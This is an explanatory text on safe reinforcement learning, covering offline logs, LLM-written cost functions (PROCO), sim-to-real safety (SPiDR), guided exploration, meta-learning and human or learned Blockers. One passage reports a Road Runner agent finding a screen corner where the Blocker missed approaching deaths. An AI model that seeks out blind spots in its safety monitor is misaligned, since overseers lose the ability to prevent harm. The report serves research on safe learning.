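The initial data for a safety critic, the baseline policy for SOOPER and the cost signal for a Lagrangian method usually come from logs of earlier behaviour, simulators, related tasks or people. These sources can reduce the harm an agent does while it learns, but some of the harm and effort only moves to an earlier stage, and misleading knowledge is often hard to notice before something goes wrong.

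### Learning from logs alone

In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from such logs until training is over. It causes no violations while it learns, but it cannot discover its mistakes by trial either. If the wheeled robot's log contains no fast reversing, a wrong estimate that fast reversing earns a high reward will stay wrong. Offline methods therefore keep the new policy $\pi$ close to the policy $\pi_b$ that collected the data:

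$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d\ \ \text{and}\ \ D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\le\epsilon$$

Here $D$ measures how differently the two policies act. Some methods learn deliberately high cost estimates and penalise risky actions. Others imitate the recorded actions and give more weight to the safer ones.

Researchers usually test these methods on the 38 datasets that *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced. According to *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), 21 of them come from Safety-Gymnasium: four tasks for each of two robots at two levels of difficulty, plus five tasks with a speed limit. The other 17 come from a second robot simulator and from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Comparing the standard algorithms on all 38 datasets took more than 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours. A single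 log can also be large. SOOPER's baseline for one navigation task came from 2 million recorded steps.

Safe reinforcement learning algorithms generated the 38 datasets in simulators, where failures do no damage and a log can contain as many failures as the learner needs. People try to prevent failures on a real machine, so its log may contain very few.

### Why a log without failures hides the danger

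Suppose a supervisor watches the wheeled robot and lifts it off the floor whenever it is about to hit a wall. The robot drives at 0.5 m/s and needs 25 centimetres to stop. If the supervisor picks it up 15 centimetres from the wall, the last recorded state is still safe, although the robot could no longer have avoided the collision by itself. Every step in the log has a cost of 0, so the log is consistent with both a cost function that is zero everywhere and one that marks the wall as a hazard. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help determine which is right.

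Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states "safe-yet-infeasible". Their method, PROCO, obtains the missing knowledge from a written description of the hazards:

1. A language model receives the meaning of the state variables, the safety rule in ordinary words, and an instruction to be stricter than the rule. It writes a cost function.
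2. PROCO tests the function on a small set of unsafe steps, at most 100, if any are available. The function must recognise all of them. It must also mark a share of the safe log as unsafe that lies within a range the designers choose. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.
3. An ensemble of dynamics models learns from the log and imagines what could happen next from each recorded state, with random noise added to the actions. PROCO keeps the imagined runs that reach a state the cost function marks as unsafe.
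4. From these runs, the agent learns which earlier states lead to harm whatever it does.

For the last step, let $h(s)$ be 1 in an unsafe state and −1 in a safe one. The agent updates its estimate by

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'}\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the predictions of the different models, so the most dangerous prediction counts. If harm is unavoidable and $n$ steps away, the estimate is $2\gamma^n-1$. A positive value means danger. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent can detect unavoidable harm up to six steps ahead, and with $\gamma=0.99$ up to 68.

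The stricter cost function helps because the models' prediction errors accumulate with each step. If it marks everything within ten centimetres of the wall as unsafe, the imagined robot reaches a marked state in fewer steps, so less error has accumulated by then.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to several offline algorithms and tested them on Safety-Gymnasium tasks whose logs contained few or no violations. PROCO consistently reduced violations, and they report that it improved safety by more than 400% on logs with no unsafe steps.

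### How wrong a language model's constraint can be

A constraint function that passes PROCO's acceptance test by recognising 100 out of 100 unsafe steps could still miss up to 3% of such steps, at 95% confidence, if the steps are independent. The true figure could be higher because the language model receives feedback from the same 100 steps and can adjust the function to fit them. The test also covers only the kinds of hazard found among those 100 steps. If no version passes within the allowed attempts, PROCO uses the one that recognised the most unsafe steps.

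When the log contains no unsafe steps, the test can detect only too much or too little caution on safe data, so a function that omits an entire kind of hazard could pass. False alarms are deliberate, because the instruction specifies a stricter rule than the real one.

The language model writes the cost function, but someone still has to know the rule and explain what each state variable means. If the description omits a hazard, the function will probably omit it too.

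### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulators can supply the failures missing from logs of careful operation, and they are fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) ran 200 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At 60 steps per second, the race car would have to drive continuously for 39 days to collect as many.

No simulator matches the real machine exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many simulators that differ in friction, mass or motor strength. But a policy that stays within its safety budget on average across the simulators can still exceed it on the real machine. For example, if a policy's safety costs in five simulators are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, its average cost of 4 is within a budget of 5, but its cost on a machine that behaves like the last simulator would be 12.

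As and colleagues proved an upper limit on the real cost:

$$\text{real cost}\ \le\ \text{average simulated cost}+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average gap}$$

The gap is the distance between the simulated and the real next state, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits. $L_C$ limits how fast expected future cost changes between states. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_C=1$, an average gap of 0.01 can add 0.99 to the cost.

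Nobody can measure the gap without data from the real machine. SPiDR therefore estimates it from the disagreement between simulators and adds it to the cost during training:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is variable $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. Suppose four simulators predict that the robot will move 10, 10, 11 and 13 centimetres during a tight turn. The variance is 1.5, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the turn's cost rises by 0.15 even if the robot hits nothing. On a straight stretch where all four predict 10 centimetres, the cost does not change. The agent learns to avoid tight turns or take them more slowly. Wendl and colleagues used the same idea to train cautious starting policies for SOOPER.

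### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation and then ran them on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials each, and on a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot, with ten trials each. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. On the car, the more cautious SPiDR policies earned no less reward, because the policies from ordinary domain randomisation often overshot the target.

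On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, an earlier method for coping with model errors, followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though it ran with its default settings. Even 50 trials without a fall would rule out only fall rates above 6%, at 95% confidence.

SPiDR's safety theorem assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true gap, and the designers cannot confirm this without real data. The simulators' predictions also differ only because of the properties that somebody chose to vary. If none of the simulators includes ice, they will all predict a normal drive across an icy floor. Some evidence suggests that SPiDR tolerates such omissions. In a simulated race-car test, the training simulator lacked some of the physics of the test environment, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the budget.

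The method needs few simulators per prediction. On three walking tasks, eight were enough to stay within the budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

### Transferring a safe guide

An agent can also use a controlled environment to learn to be safe before its task is known. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy called the safe guide, or SaGui, in an environment that gives a cost signal but no task reward. An artificial reward for varied actions and for moving far from the previous state encourages the policy to explore as much of the environment as it safely can.

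Once the real task is known, a second policy, the student, starts to learn it. The guide collects the first data in the real environment, and the student imitates the guide while its own behaviour is unreliable. The guide's influence fades as the student becomes safer. The same guide can help train many students for different tasks.

The guide is safe on the new task if its actions have the same expected cost there as in the controlled environment and the new budget is at least as large as the old one. The first condition would fail if, for example, the guide was trained on carpet and the new task had a freshly waxed floor.

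Yang and colleagues measure the benefit of the guide by comparing the guided agent with one that learns from scratch. Suppose the cost budget is 25, and an agent without a guide starts at a cost of 60 and needs a million steps to get below 25. If the guided agent starts at 20, it avoids the initial excess of 35 and a million unsafe steps. In their experiments, the guided student learned faster than an agent that started from scratch or adapted an existing policy, and it did not violate the constraint on the new task. The comparison leaves out the guide's unsafe steps during its own training, which is reasonable only if the guide trained where those steps could do no harm.

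### Learning from a family of tasks

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) works out how much data an agent can save by learning from related tasks. The agent first trains in simulation on many tasks from one family, such as the same room with different floors. It keeps a set of tasks chosen so that nearly every task in the family is close to one in the set, and finds a good policy for each task it keeps. It also finds one policy that is safe on all of them by a margin $\zeta$.

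On the new, real task, the agent starts with the policy that is safe everywhere. It then picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward and mixes it in:

1. The agent runs the stored policy in a small share of episodes and the safe policy in the rest. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1, the share starts at about 5%.
2. It compares the measured reward and cost with the values predicted from training. If they differ by more than chance allows, it discards the stored policy and tries the next best.
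3. Otherwise it raises the share. If all goes well, eight further increases bring it above one half.

With high probability, every mixture satisfies the constraint in expectation, though a single episode may not. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples from the new task compares with the best earlier guarantee for safe exploration as follows:

$$\text{with related tasks:}\ \ \frac{N}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{without:}\ \ \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^6\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

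For a grid of 49 cells with four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent saves data as long as the number of representative tasks, $N$, is below about 96,000.

Whether training on related tasks is worthwhile depends mostly on how many properties vary between tasks. With $\zeta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, every task must lie within about 0.0005 of a representative one. If only the floor's slipperiness varies, evenly between 0 and 1, this takes roughly 2,000 tasks, and the new task needs 48 times fewer samples than it would without training. If a second property varies just as much, the number of tasks $N$ rises to about 4 million, and the agent would do better to ignore the related tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour also proved that no algorithm can improve on their formula for the hardest families of tasks.

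The test used a grid of this size in which only the probability of a random move varied. Over ten new tasks, the agent lost about half as much reward while learning as it did with the best of three other methods. The method did not reduce violations, because all four methods started from the same safe policy and none broke the constraint. Finding that policy was unusually easy, since a policy that is safe on the grid with the highest probability of a random move is safe on all the others.

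### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Simulators help little when the danger depends on how people will react, because human reactions are hard to simulate. A person can instead watch the real agent and stop it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each action replaced.

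A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, so the researchers set the Blocker's threshold low and raised it only until the agent could learn the game.

In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own barriers. The agent learned both games without a catastrophe, whereas agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each. For Pong, the same Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that had learned to seek out the bottom of the screen.

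A penalty alone did not give the same protection. An agent that lost a large amount of reward for each catastrophe, but was not blocked, never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the probability of the forbidden action repeatedly rose, at times to 30%, because the network forgot what it had learned. The Blocker therefore has to stay on after training, like the shields that engineers build from a model.

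Road Runner was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect an approaching death. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This was 50 times lower than without supervision, but still about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

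### How much labour harder tasks would take

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker must see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

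The figure was this low because an untrained agent attempts a catastrophe every few minutes. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If the supervisor had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 111 days.

| Task | Observations | Time for each | Total, without breaks |
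|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 19,920 | 0.8 s | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, agent that avoids the zone | 12 million | 0.8 s | 111 days |
| Montezuma's Revenge, fastest possible | 100 million | 0.1 s | 116 days |
| Montezuma's Revenge, speed as in Pong | 100 million | 0.8 s | 2.5 years |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a character can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the human labour would take a year or more. The last two rows use the shortest time they consider possible for a person and the speed they measured in Pong. At 40 hours a week, 2.5 years of continuous watching would take a person more than ten years.

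The formula implies that a more careful agent makes the supervisor's job longer, because dangerous examples become rarer. Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, and algorithms that call the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. They also chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Preventing a car from entering a bend too fast to steer safely would require the supervisor to think further ahead.

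Later methods make more use of each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two of them. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction need not be good. HIL-SERL stores corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. But an operator generally still has to watch, decide when to step in and choose the correction. *UniIntervene++* assigns these tasks to a second agent, which learns alongside the policy, and keeps the person as a backup.

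### Learning the cost function from labels

People can also judge behaviour afterwards, so they don't have to react quickly, but they can't prevent harm that has already happened. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces RLSF for cases in which the budget is known but nobody can write down the cost function. After each round of training, an evaluator looks at some of the agent's episodes, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. A Lagrangian method then trains the policy with the cost function learned from these labels.

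The difficulty is to find out which step in a long segment was to blame. The obvious approach multiplies the estimated probabilities that each step was safe. But if each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is only 0.7%, and training on such small numbers becomes unstable. RLSF simply gives every step the label of its segment. The estimated probability that a state and action are safe is then

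$$\hat p=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments. Anything below one half has a cost of 1.

Suppose the wheeled robot crosses the hall in 100 labelled episodes and hits something in another room in 60 of them. Only 40 of the episodes are safe, so the hall gets an estimate of 0.4 and counts as a hazard, although nothing happens there. A real hazard never appears in a safe segment, so if the labels are right and cover every state, RLSF can overestimate the cost but not underestimate it. False alarms can persist because an agent that avoids the hall collects no evidence that the hall is safe.

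To save labels, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes with enough unfamiliar states. The numbers still varied greatly:

| Task | Episodes shown | Steps per segment | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot with a forbidden area | 647 | 1,000 | 647 |
| Point robot circling between two boundaries | 890 | 500 | 890 |
| Walking robot with a speed limit | 4,170 | 1,000 | 4,170 |
| Car on a blocked road | 6,242 | 1 | 624,000 |
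| Point robot reaching a goal among obstacles | 7,892 | 1 | 7.9 million |

In the tasks with obstacles, contact was so brief that every step needed its own label. At Saunders and colleagues' figure of 0.8 seconds per label, 7.9 million labels would take about 1,750 hours, or 44 working weeks. For the circling robot, labeling 890 episodes would take a little over seven hours if each took half a minute to watch. These times are hypothetical because a script generated all the labels from the true cost function. People would be slower than the script and would make mistakes.

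In seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of a Lagrangian method that knew the true costs. The circling robot broke the constraint on 1.9% of steps with RLSF, compared with 0.4% with the Lagrangian method. Without any new labels, a four-legged robot trained with the cost function learned for the point robot stayed within the budget in the goal task and earned slightly less reward than with the true costs.

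RLSF reduces the work of describing hazards, but the agent has to encounter a hazard before anyone can label it. Like RLSF, *TraCeS* (2025) tries to identify which steps made a run unsafe when only whole runs have labels.

### When a more accurate prior leads to more failures

Knowledge from any of these sources can vary in accuracy and in how much weight the agent gives it. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) varied both in a simple test where an agent had to cross a narrow bridge on a 20×20 grid without entering unsafe cells. Each action had its intended result 96% of the time and each of four other results 1% of the time. The agent could see which cells within two steps were unsafe, but had to learn the effects of its actions.

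The agent keeps a count for each possible result of each action in each cell. The estimated probability of a result is its share of the total, and every observed move adds one to a count. The prior consists of the counts at the start:

| Prior | Count for the intended move | Count for each slip | Estimated chance of one slip | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 20% | 16% |
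| Rough | 12 | 1 | 6.25% | 5.9% |
| Accurate | 96 | 1 | 1% | 1% |

From these beliefs the agent calculates the mean $\bar\varrho$ and variance $V$ of the risk of entering an unsafe cell within the next two steps. It allows an action only if

$$\bar\varrho+\sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}\ \le\ \Phi_{\max}$$

where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable risk and $C$ is the required confidence, which falls towards zero as the agent visits a cell more often. If no action qualifies, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk. The results are averages over ten agents:

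| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Successful crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54.2 |
| Flat | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 417.9 |
| Rough | 33% | 500 | 424 | 32.1 |
| Rough | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| None (ordinary Q-learning) | – | 1,500 | 415 | 990.5 |

With a risk limit of 1%, the agent with the accurate prior failed almost 30 times as often as the one with the rough prior. The agent with the accurate prior correctly estimated that a robot next to an unsafe cell has a 1% chance of slipping into it, so it regularly walked along the edge. The agent with the rough prior overestimated that chance at 6.25%, so it stayed one cell further away and failed less often.

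The accurate agent failed in 2.9% of episodes while staying within its 1% risk limit. The limit applies only to the next two steps, so the risk adds up over an episode when the agent takes several steps along the edge. When Mitta and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.33%, the agent failed in 0.22% of episodes and learned to cross faster than with any other setting.

The agent with the flat prior failed more often under a strict risk limit, in 28% of episodes with a limit of 1% compared with 11% with a limit of 33%. Near a hazard, every action seemed too risky, so it picked one at random. If the result happened to be harmless, that action then looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one cell it chose to stand still and moved on only when it slipped.

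The prior matters for a long time because the agent learns about each cell separately. With 400 cells and five actions, it keeps 2,000 sets of counts, and 500 episodes of at most 400 steps allow an average of 100 tries for each. After 100 tries with one slip towards the hazard, the estimate is 1.9% with the flat prior, 1.7% with the rough one and 1% with the accurate one. If the limit is 1%, the agent would be allowed to step along the edge only with the accurate prior.

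The rough prior lost its advantage when Mitta and colleagues made a small change to the task by adding diagonal moves. Over 500 episodes, the agent with the rough prior failed 14.5 times and crossed the bridge only 17.6 times, while the agent with the accurate prior failed 15.4 times but crossed 392 times. With the stricter limit, the agent with the accurate prior failed 2.2 times and crossed 430 times. An accurate prior with a strict limit was therefore a more dependable source of safety than an inaccurate prior that happened to err toward caution.
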